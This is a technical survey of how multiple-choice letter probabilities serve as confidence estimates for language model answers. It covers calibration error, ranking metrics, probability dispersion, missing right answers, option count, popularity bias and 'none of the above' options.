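# Option order and framing effects in multiple-choice uncertainty estimates from language models

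## How a multiple-choice question yields a confidence for an open answer

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. When the whole answer is a single token, as with true or false, that probability can also serve as a measure of the model's confidence. But most questions people ask these models are open, with answers that range from a phrase to several pages.

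Multiple-choice uncertainty estimation gets a confidence for an open answer by turning the open question into a multiple-choice one. The model first proposes several answers, called candidates. A second prompt lists the candidates under letters and asks the model to pick one. Once a candidate has a letter and a position in the question, it is called an option. The probability the model gives to an option's letter as the next token is the letter probability, which serves as the confidence in that answer. More broadly, confidence means any number read as the model's degree of belief that an answer is right. Such numbers help a system decide which answers to give, which to withhold and when to ask a person. Letter probabilities also depend on the candidates listed, their wording and their order.

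### Why the probability of the sentence is a poor confidence

A model already assigns a probability to any complete answer. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. With $x$ for the question and $y = y^1 \dots y^l$ for an answer of $l$ tokens, the logarithm of that product is the sequence likelihood:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x)$$

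No factor exceeds 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of ten tokens gets about 0.90, one of 286 tokens about 0.06, and one of 2,403 tokens roughly 3 in 100 billion. The two larger lengths are the average response lengths that Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* for a set of simple arithmetic problems and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A more refined score in their benchmark, which also multiplies values token by token, fell towards zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

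Paraphrase also splits an answer's probability across several strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those strings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the model answers Paris 95% of the time, but the most likely string has a probability of only 0.50. A wrong answer with only one natural phrasing keeps all its probability in one string, so comparing the two answers by single strings is unfair.

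The usual repair for length is to take the average of the logarithms instead of their sum:

$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x)$$

Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which no longer falls just because the answer is long. But it treats all tokens as equally important. In the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words might have a probability of 0.99 each and "Sydney" one of 0.30. The length-normalised score would then be 0.81, because the five words that carry no information about the answer raise the average. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, avoids such averages partly because phrasing, relevance and length can all distort them.

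### From four samples to one letter

Labeling the options with letters removes both problems, because every option, long or short, then has a one-token label. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) developed this method for general question answering, shortly after a robotics group had used it for robots that ask for help. Their main model was PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from the same year, and their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions.

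For each question, the researchers sampled four answers from the model at temperature 1.0, so each token was drawn with the probability the model assigned it. They sampled the answers one at a time because they found that asking for several different answers in a single request gave worse ones. After removing duplicates, they labeled each remaining answer with a letter and gave the model the question again, with the lettered list and an instruction to choose. The option whose letter has the highest probability as the next token is the selected answer, and that probability is its confidence.

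Some probability always goes to tokens that are not letters on the list, so most researchers rescale. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define the confidence in option $j$ of four as

$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(j' \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(j \mid x)$ is the model's raw probability for the letter. If A has 0.30, the other three letters 0.10 between them, and unrelated tokens the remaining 0.60, the confidence in A comes out at 0.75. Ren and colleagues used the rescaled value only to select an answer. To compare answers across questions they kept the raw log-probability, because two correct options on one list have to share a total of 1 after rescaling. This splitting is called probability dispersion. The raw value softens the problem without removing it, since the options still compete for the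 same next token.

### Calibration and ranking

Two different properties make a confidence useful, and the literature often runs them together. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compute it by sorting $N$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, usually ten, and averaging the gaps:

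$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, acc is the share of its answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Some papers use groups with equal numbers of answers and others divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The other property is ranking, which calibration-AUC measures as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. Despite its name, calibration-AUC does not measure calibration, because any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves it unchanged. Ranking matters for selective answering, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough.

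Suppose a model answers ten questions, five correctly with 99% confidence and five incorrectly with 95%. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the Calibration-AUC is a perfect 1. But all ten fall in the top group, between 90% and 100%, where average confidence is 97% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.47. A designer with labelled past cases would set the threshold at 97% and get no errors, while one who trusted the stated confidences and accepted every answer above 90% would be wrong half the time.

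Xiao and colleagues point out that a model which gives 25% to each of four options, whatever the question, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its confidence also never separates a right answer from a wrong one. A low ECE alone is therefore little evidence that a system could safely use the model's confidence to decide when to abstain.

### What the letters achieved

Ren and colleagues measured ranking, partly because some of their scores were not probabilities and so had no ECE. The table gives their PaLM-2 results, as percentages, on TruthfulQA and on TL;DR, which involves summarising Reddit posts.

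| Score | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: Calibration-AUC | TL;DR: accuracy | TL;DR: Calibration-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.23 | 39.80 | 65.80 | 49.75 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.75 | 50.09 | 69.40 | 53.20 |
| Letter choice | 58.26 | 53.17 | 70.20 | 46.65 |

These figures are dated, but their pattern is still instructive. On TruthfulQA, sequence likelihood ranked answers worse than chance, as wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Normalising for length brought the ranking up to chance. Letter choice was ten points more accurate than sequence likelihood, but its Calibration-AUC, which measures ranking across questions, was only 53.17. On the summaries, its ranking was worse than that of both likelihoods. GPT-3, the other model in the study, showed the same pattern on TruthfulQA, where letter choice had an accuracy of 72.24 but a Calibration-AUC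 of 47.97.

The letter probabilities were good at picking the best of four answers but poor at telling an easy question from a hard one. This is roughly what one should expect, because they measure each option against the other options. A mediocre answer can get a high probability if the other three are bad, while an excellent answer does not if another option is also excellent. On TruthfulQA, the ranking score rose above 70 only when Ren and colleagues let the model reject the whole list or asked it about the chosen answer by itself. All the TruthfulQA numbers are subject to some grading error, because a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged which answers were right and matched human raters 90–95% of the time.

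### Calibration before and after post-training

The case for using letter probabilities as confidence estimates rested on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They gave multiple-choice questions from a wide range of tests to models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In the largest models, letter probabilities tracked accuracy closely, even on TruthfulQA and on a logic test that was hard for all the models. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt contained a few worked examples. The prompt had to show the options, because otherwise the model would split its probability between paraphrases of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

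The evidence that models assign calibrated probabilities to answer letters is sound, but it comes from exam and benchmark questions, most of which had one right answer and wrong answers written by people. A list sampled from the model may instead contain several right answers or none. Kadavath and colleagues also found signs that models judge their own samples less well than options from elsewhere.

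Nearly all their tests also used base models, which have only been pre-trained on large amounts of text. There is a theoretical reason to expect these models to be calibrated. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that comes next. If a model put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering that figure would reduce the penalty, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that base models reach this state, and offer partial proofs and a good deal of experimental support.

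Post-training gives no such guarantee. This later training turns a base model into an assistant. The model is fine-tuned on example instructions and responses, then learns from people's preferences through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models and found that their letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem. This divides the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution. With two options, a 97% confidence becomes 80%.

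He et al. studied why post-trained models are less well calibrated. They compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on seven tasks, and every post-trained version had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. Worked examples in the prompt helped the base models a great deal but did little for the post-trained ones. The researchers distinguished uncertainty about which option to choose from uncertainty about whether to begin the reply with a letter. In small controlled experiments, training a model only to reply in the right format left its calibration close to that of the base model, but training it on which option to choose made it overconfident on unrelated questions, even though the training task was trivial.

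By 2025, it appeared that fine-tuning could at least partly repair the damage to calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. On held-out questions from the same sources, ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. They had chosen these models for their poor calibration, so the starting figures are not evidence of how well a typical model is calibrated. On a science test outside the training data, plain temperature scaling matched or beat the new method for two of the four models.

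Müller and colleagues measured letter probabilities in newer open models, released between mid-2024 and August 2025. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, though the Mistral family was a notable exception. The team calls this polarisation, as distinct from overconfidence. Overconfident scores may still rank answers and respond to temperature scaling, but a score that is 0.99 for every question doesn't separate likely correct answers from likely errors, and no later adjustment can recover that information. ECE can hide this problem because it will be low if the model's accuracy happens to be close to the constant score.

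Results for reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, differed by developer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the letter probabilities collapsed just as in instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, they stayed spread out, and calibration was about as good as in the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, since it does not follow model size or architecture, but the developers have not published enough about their training to test this.

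Two other papers report compatible effects of reinforcement learning, one on calibration and the other on ranking. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECE above 0.3 for all the models it tested on mathematics, and finds that training on automatically checkable answers raises confidence further. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes a model's confidence after reasoning better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It adds that a model's confidence before and after reasoning can differ in quality, so one figure per model is not enough.

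A reasonable default is to assume that a letter probability from a current assistant is too high to take at face value but may still be useful for ranking answers. Anyone using it has to check both assumptions on the model in question.

### When the letters hold almost no probability

Rescaling can also mislead because it returns four numbers that add up to 1 even when the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many readers in a hundred would answer it correctly, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was an answer letter. The model was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $10^{-15}$, but the scoring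 code still rescaled them. In a larger test, forecasts from three Qwen3 models scored an average of 0.49 at ranking readers' success, which is chance level. Starting the model's reply with the opening words of a forecast raised this to 0.62.

Rescaling is still worthwhile. Müller and colleagues found that rescaled letter probabilities were better calibrated than raw ones, because the raw ones mostly reflected whether the model had picked up the format. With the prompt they adopted, the four letters held on average 99% of the probability in instruction-tuned models and 24% in base models. It makes sense to rescale but also keep the letters' original total, since a low total can be a warning sign. A low total doesn't always make a score useless, though. Guo and colleagues found that a true-or-false score based on almost no probability still ranked answers fairly well.

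### Letter probability, frequency and stated confidence

The probability of the option letter is one of several ways to estimate a model's confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, collects 27 methods and sorts them into those that use token probabilities, those that compare repeated answers and those that ask the model for a number. Letter probability belongs to the first group and needs only one more token once the list of options exists.

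Frequency over repeated answers dispenses with the list. The model answers the open question several times, and the confidence in an answer is the share of samples that agree with it. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) writes this, for ten samples, as

$$c(o) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{m=1}^{10} \mathbb{I}\left[a(o^{(m)}) \equiv a(o)\right]$$

where $a(o)$ is the final answer in response $o$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. "Paris" and "It's Paris" now count together. The price is ten full responses, a scale that moves in steps of a tenth, and some reliable way to decide when two answers are equivalent. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also score 100%.

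Studies disagree about how well frequency works after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues find it calibrated in base models that answer briefly, but unreliable after instruction tuning or when the model reasons step by step. Müller and colleagues find it well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models on long scientific answers, and the only one of their four methods that stayed reliable. Differences in measurement probably explain some of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately, so three of every four judgments concern a wrong option, which is often easy to reject. Their main statistic is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy, and a model that is overconfident by a constant amount would still score perfectly on it. Frequency looks like the strongest of the three signals, but it is less certain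 that 70% agreement means 70% accuracy in a given assistant.

The last option is to ask the model to state its confidence. This takes only a few tokens and works with any model, which is why *I-CALM* relies on it. But models give only a handful of round, high numbers. Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, and somewhat better results in gpt-oss. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over all the digits the model might have written in its reply, weighted by their probabilities. With Qwen3-32B, this spread the scores out and slightly improved their ranking, but it again requires token probabilities.

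Researchers' choice of method often depends on whether they can access those probabilities. Ren and colleagues could not run all their methods on GPT-3, because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, and several of those could be versions of the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space. At the time, the interface returned no token probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) still covers only open-weight models because of such restrictions, as do Müller and colleagues. The evidence on letter probabilities therefore comes mainly from models that are less capable than the best closed ones.

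If a provider hides the probabilities, stated confidence and frequency are still available. One can also approximate the letter probability by asking the lettered question many times and counting how often the model chooses each letter. This estimate is noisy. If the true probability is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.13 with ten repetitions and 0.04 with a hundred. The method also assumes that the provider samples at temperature 1. For a reasoning model, it has the advantage that each repetition starts a new line of reasoning, whereas a single letter probability reflects only the reasoning that came before it.

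A confidence estimated by counting letters still depends on the list of options, which can distort it in three ways. The first is the choice of candidates. Removing "Sydney" from a list of possible capitals of Australia raises the rescaled confidence in "Canberra" without any new evidence about Canberra. The second is wording, since a model may give more probability to a fuller or more assured phrasing of the same city than to the bare name. The third is order, since a model can give "Canberra" a different probability under A than under D, even though the answer is the same.

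## How the choice of candidates changes the confidence

A rescaled letter probability is an option's share of the total probability across the list, so the same answer can get a high or low confidence depending on the other options. A value of 0.75 means the model gives this option three times the probability of all the others combined. Readers can interpret that as a 75% chance of being right only if the list contains exactly one right answer, and a list sampled from the model may contain none or several.

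### The same answer listed twice

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia, and the sampled options are "Canberra", "the city of Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The option letters get probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.06 and 0.04. A system that answers only when one option scores above 0.7 will abstain, although the two correct options total 0.9. This is the simplest form of probability dispersion. The split is not a model error, because the format requires a single letter and the first two options are equally correct.

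Adding the duplicates' shares together fixes this case, giving 0.90, the model's real degree of belief. Deleting one duplicate before asking gives about 0.82 if the remaining options keep their proportions (0.45 out of 0.55), which is also above the threshold. Either way, the system has to recognise that the two strings mean the same thing. A character-by-character comparison fails to match "Canberra" with "the city of Canberra". Grouping by meaning matches them, but it can also merge answers that differ, such as "1912" and "the early 1910s", and then the precise answer gets probability that belongs to the vague one.

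The even split in this example is an idealisation. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial decision models, which return probabilities over a list of choices without generating text: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. Each list held five identical copies of one right answer, differing only in their random labels, and each copy took every position in turn. An even split would give each copy 0.20, but the gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two. Those two gave much more probability to whichever copy came first. On one list, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the five copies 0.82, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.09.

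Dispersion does not reduce confidence by a predictable factor. With two copies, the larger share could be anything from half the total to nearly all of it, and multiplying that share by the number of copies would often give a figure above 1. Adding the shares gives the correct total however unevenly they are split. Munot did not test ordinary language models, so we can only infer the size of their gaps by analogy.

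### Several different right answers

Merging works because one can tell that two answers are equivalent without knowing whether either is right. It does not help when a question has several different right answers. A model asked for an over-the-counter headache drug may propose both ibuprofen and acetaminophen. These are different drugs, so they should stay separate, but they still split the same probability.

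Munot measured this competition with three kinds of list: software tools for a user's request, passages that support the answer to a question, and articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. Each list had at least two correct choices, and the instruction asked for all of them. The correct choice with the second-highest probability averaged 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the model and dataset. When Munot deleted the correct choice with the highest probability and asked again, the second rose to between 0.53 and 0.71, although the evidence for it had not changed.

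Two right choices can differ in relevance, so the original gap between them is not in itself an error. But it makes it hard to find them all with a threshold. The models ranked every right choice above every wrong one in 52–85% of the lists, but even the best threshold for each dataset, picked in hindsight, recovered the exact set of right choices in only 34–64%. Those thresholds lay between 0.02 and 0.08, far below what a designer would choose in advance.

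Measuring confidence by how often a model repeats an answer has the same weakness. To study it, Wang, Ni and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers each (*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, 2026). Most questions came from a template such as "name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years added right answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

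| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Average agreement between samples | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 |

Agreement between samples fell even though the questions became easier. Stated confidence hardly moved, but it was far too high throughout. Agreement fell by 15.4 points in the bigger model and 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to knowledge, since a model that knows only one prizewinner will keep naming that person, while one that knows five will alternate between them. Dispersion may therefore get worse as models improve.

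Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, on the grounds that a model with several good answers should be confident in the question as a whole. On single-answer questions, this method ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as agreement did, with a Calibration-AUC of 80.5 against 80.2. On an equal mix of all four question types, it did slightly better than agreement, at 76.7 against 75.3, but both methods scored lower than they had on single-answer questions.

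The remedy does not work for letter probabilities that have been rescaled to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that first rescaled the answers' probabilities in this way. Without a cut-off for improbable answers, every question had the same total, so the Calibration-AUC was exactly 50. Rescaled letter probabilities also have the same total for every question. To combine the probabilities of different correct options, a system would have to know which options were correct, which is what the confidence was supposed to help determine.

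### Taking the logarithm

To limit dispersion, Ren and colleagues compared answers by the raw log-probability of the letter, without rescaling over the list. Any benefit must come from leaving out the rescaling, because the logarithm preserves order, and every threshold on it corresponds to a threshold on the probability. For example, a threshold of 0.7 becomes −0.36, and a probability of 0.45 becomes −0.80, which is still below the threshold.

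Even then, the score is normalised, only over a larger set. If $z_i$ is the raw score the model gives to the letter of option $i$, and $V$ is the model's whole vocabulary,

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}$$

The letters of the other options are tokens in $V$, so probability given to them still lowers the score of option $i$. If a single Canberra option had a probability of 0.90, its logarithm would be −0.11. Splitting that probability equally between two options lowers each logarithm to −0.80, a loss of $\log 2$, the same as after rescaling. The raw and rescaled scores differ much only when tokens other than the option letters receive substantial probability. With Müller and colleagues' prompt, instruction-tuned models put 99% of the probability on the letters, so the raw score for each Canberra option would be 0.446 instead of 0.45.

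Ren and colleagues took the idea from image classification, where a picture can belong to several classes and earlier researchers had preferred the raw score $z_i$ to the probability. The raw score avoids the shared total, but the standard training objective constrains only the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. A raw score of 12 on one question therefore may not mean the same as 12 on another. The other candidates can also still affect $z_i$, because the model processes the whole list before computing it.

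Ren and colleagues concede that even the unnormalised score depends on the other candidates, and that a fair comparison between questions needs one that does not. In their preferred method, they use the letters only to choose an answer, then discard the letter score and ask the model about the chosen answer separately.

Leaving out the rescaling is more useful against bad lists, because it preserves the warning sign of a low total on the letters.

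### A list with no right answer

If the list holds only Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, the rescaled probabilities still sum to 1, so at least one city must get 0.25 or more. The highest probability can be much larger than that, because Sydney may well be a far more likely mistake for the model than Perth. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.7 could then give a wrong answer, even though the model would have answered no if asked whether Sydney is the capital.

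Munot removed every correct choice from the lists and recorded the probability of the top remaining choice. The averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.87. Most lists had ten choices, so an even spread would give each about 0.10. Even when the remaining choices were unrelated to the request, the averages were between 0.49 and 0.79. GPT-6 Luna Decisions can decline to answer and often did so on lists of unrelated choices, but the other two models answered every time.

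The contrast is clearest in the legal cases. When exactly one of the ten articles was right, all three models were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 to 0.03. When none was right, their average confidence was 0.83 to 0.87 and their accuracy was necessarily zero. A model that is well calibrated when the list contains one right answer can therefore still be badly overconfident when the list contains none. The usual remedy is to add "none of the above" as an option.

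### When the experimenter supplies the right answer

Most studies of multiple-choice confidence avoid both dispersion and missing answers because a person or another model has written the options around a known right answer. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measures the effect of providing such a list, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard. Six models answered each question twice, first without options and then with a shuffled list of the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Each time, the model also gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The table covers four of the six models.

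| Model | Accuracy, open question | Accuracy, with list | ECE, open question | ECE, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.14% | 73.42% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.37% | 65.40% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.46% | 47.43% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.79% | 44.01% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

The list seems to have lowered both models' ECE by raising their accuracy, not by improving their judgment of their own knowledge. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE roughly recovers the average confidence. This gives 0.80 for GPT-4o on the open questions and at most 0.77 with the list, and 0.82 for GPT-4-turbo in both cases. Both models therefore stated much the same confidence with the list as without it.

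Some of that rise comes from guessing. A model that could answer 35% of the questions without seeing options, and guessed among four options on the rest, would score 51%. GPT-4o did better than that because recognising an answer, or ruling out the others, is easier than recalling one. But the options didn't always help. Chhikara counted 1,569 questions where seeing them helped GPT-4o and 137 where it hurt.

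The prompt also included a guarantee that the right answer was among the options. No one can give that guarantee when the model writes its own candidates. If GPT-4o sampled four answers to each SimpleQA question and 35% of all the samples were right, between 18% and 65% of the lists would lack the right answer. The share would be 18% ($0.65^4$) if every question were equally hard, and 65% if the model always answered the same 35% of questions correctly and always missed the rest. The same calculation gives 82–95% for Llama 3 8B.

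*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) shows the gap between recall and recognition in a different task. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal states, in this case to find a secret word. When the researchers scored a known set of 20 candidate words instead of letting the oracles write freely, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for the two weakest. Confidence was also well calibrated without further adjustment. When none of twenty free answers named the secret word, a list made from those answers would not have included it, but the oracles still picked it from the known list about one time in four, compared with one in twenty by chance.

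Accuracy and calibration figures from supplied lists are best treated as an upper limit for a system that writes its own candidates. The relevant test samples candidates from the same model, keeps the lists that contain no correct answer, and counts any choice from those lists as wrong.

### The number of options

Adding wrong options usually lowers both accuracy and confidence, and calibration depends on which falls faster. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) varied the number of options from a few to 60, using factual relations in which each answer belongs to one subject. They wrote out each option as a full statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", rather than using letters. They then computed each statement's likelihood and rescaled the likelihoods over the list. They measured calibration with a version of ECE that has the same number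 of answers in each group.

In text-generating models with under a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy as the list of options grew, which narrowed the gap between them (the calibration error). The effect was weaker in larger text-generating models and in masked models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words. In Qwen3.5-4B and the smaller BERT model, accuracy initially fell faster than confidence, so the error rose. In the larger text-generating models and the masked models, the error levelled off after 15 to 20 options. The researchers conclude that a reliable estimate needs a fairly long list.

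Kissling and colleagues also found that list length explained most of an apparent difference in calibration between two datasets. The models had looked much worse calibrated on the dataset with four options per question. But when the researchers cut the other dataset's lists to five options, models with the same accuracy had nearly the same calibration error on the two datasets. GPT-2 Large, at 49% accuracy, had an error of 0.33 on the shortened lists, and OPT-6.7B, also at 49%, had an error of 0.32 on the four-option dataset. Calibration error therefore depends on the number of options as well as the model, which makes results from tests with different numbers of options hard to compare.

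Fifteen or 20 options is a poor target for lists sampled from a model. The experiment drew its wrong options from a bank of known, distinct answers. A model that is fairly sure of its answer will mostly repeat itself, so further samples add duplicates, which cause dispersion. Asking for deliberately different answers produces a longer list but does not ensure that only one is right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), which uses such alternatives to scale down stated confidence, acknowledges that there is little guarantee they are mutually exclusive. Models are also more likely to favor early positions when a lettered list is very long. Kissling and colleagues warn that their error values are unlikely to transfer to settings without predefined options.

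### Famous wrong answers

Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied fame as one possible reason in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 factual questions. GPT-4o wrote twenty wrong answers to each, and the researchers measured every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They then built several versions of each question with the same right answer and different wrong ones. The baseline used three random wrong answers. The "popular trap" used the three most popular wrong answers, all more popular than the right answer, and a reverse version used only wrong answers less popular than the right one.

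Across 22 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation on the trap lists between being right and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.88. The paper presents this as strong evidence that models prefer famous answers. But the right answer was the least popular option on every trap list, so any wrong answer was a more popular choice. A program that picked letters at random would also show a strong negative correlation.

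Accuracy is a better test, and it barely changed. It was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. They also note that 29% of the errors in the trap occurred on questions the same model got right in the reverse version. But because overall accuracy was about equal, roughly as many questions must have changed in the opposite direction.

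There is better evidence of a moderate effect. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions combine several facts, three stronger closed models were less accurate in the trap than in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4% and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. In another version, the right answer was "none of the above" and the wrong answers were one famous candidate and two obscure ones. The open models chose the famous candidate 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which leaves an average of about 27% for each obscure candidate. The models seem to choose some answers because they are famous, but far less often than the correlation implies.

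More worryingly, the models' letter probabilities barely differed between choices that were usually wrong and choices that were right far more often. On MuSiQue, the 22 models were right 3.5% of the time when they chose a very popular option, with an average confidence of 0.52, and 46% of the time when they chose an unpopular one, with an average confidence of 0.53. The design of the lists explains much of the difference in accuracy, but not why the models were about as confident in both cases.

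Adding answer options can even make a model miss questions it answers correctly without them. Abdallah and colleagues asked five open models the MuSiQue questions without options and kept those that each model answered correctly. When the same questions listed the correct answer with three more popular wrong ones, the models chose correctly only 52% of the time. Without a matching figure for random wrong answers, we can't tell how much of this drop is due to the wrong answers' popularity and how much to the multiple-choice format.

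The paper's correction, PopDebias, assumes that each letter probability $p_i$ mixes the model's real belief with a preference for popular options. It gives each option $o_i$ a weight that falls with its popularity, and then rescales:

$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\text{Pop}(o_i)}{\max_j \text{Pop}(o_j)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}$$

The strength $b$ varies by question, and a small regression predicts it from the options' popularity and the language model's confidence. The researchers fit this regression on a tenth of the data, where they know the right answers, to estimate how much more popular the chosen option is than the right one. The last step moves all the probabilities towards an even split, and moves them further when $b$ and the original confidence are high.

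In the paper's worked example, four options, of which the third is correct, have popularities of 0.92, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.40 and letter probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. With $b = 0.732$, the weights are 0.268, 0.523, 0.722 and 0.682, and the final probabilities are 0.230, 0.264, 0.284 and 0.222. The correction ranks the right answer first, but with a confidence barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess, so any system with a sensible threshold would still abstain.

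In the popular trap, PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. This is weak evidence of how well it would work in real use, because always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100%. The baseline is a fairer guide, and accuracy rose by 7.2 points there. Even that gain may overstate the method's benefit, since about half of the right answers were already very unpopular. For two models on the largest of the four datasets, the correction also reduced expected calibration error (ECE) much more in the trap (60–67%) than in the baseline (16–21%).

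It is unclear whether PopDebias would help with candidates that a model generates itself. These candidates may well lean towards famous names, because the probability a model gives to a name correlates with the name's page views (0.70 on average over the 22 models). But the most famous name will sometimes be the right answer, and the correction needs labelled examples to estimate how often. It also needs a popularity score for every option, which is easy to find for a person or a city but does not exist for a paragraph of advice.

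## Adding "none of the above" to the list

"None of the above" lets the model reject a list that contains no right answer. The system can abstain when the model chooses this option. Even when the model chooses another option, the probability it assigns to "none of the above" can serve as a measure of doubt about the whole list.

Ren and colleagues used the option in this second way. They added "none of the above" to the sampled answers but still selected the sampled answer with the highest letter probability, so the extra option could never be the final answer. Their confidence score for the selected answer was $-p_{\text{none}}$, the negative of the probability of "none of the above". The table gives their PaLM-2 results in per cent. In the second row, the model had first criticised and rewritten each sampled answer.

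| Task | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Calibration-AUC without it | Calibration-AUC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.26 | 58.13 | 53.17 | 72.59 |
| TruthfulQA, rewritten answers | 64.87 | 64.60 | 50.41 | 66.92 |
| TL;DR summaries | 70.20 | 70.80 | 46.65 | 49.54 |

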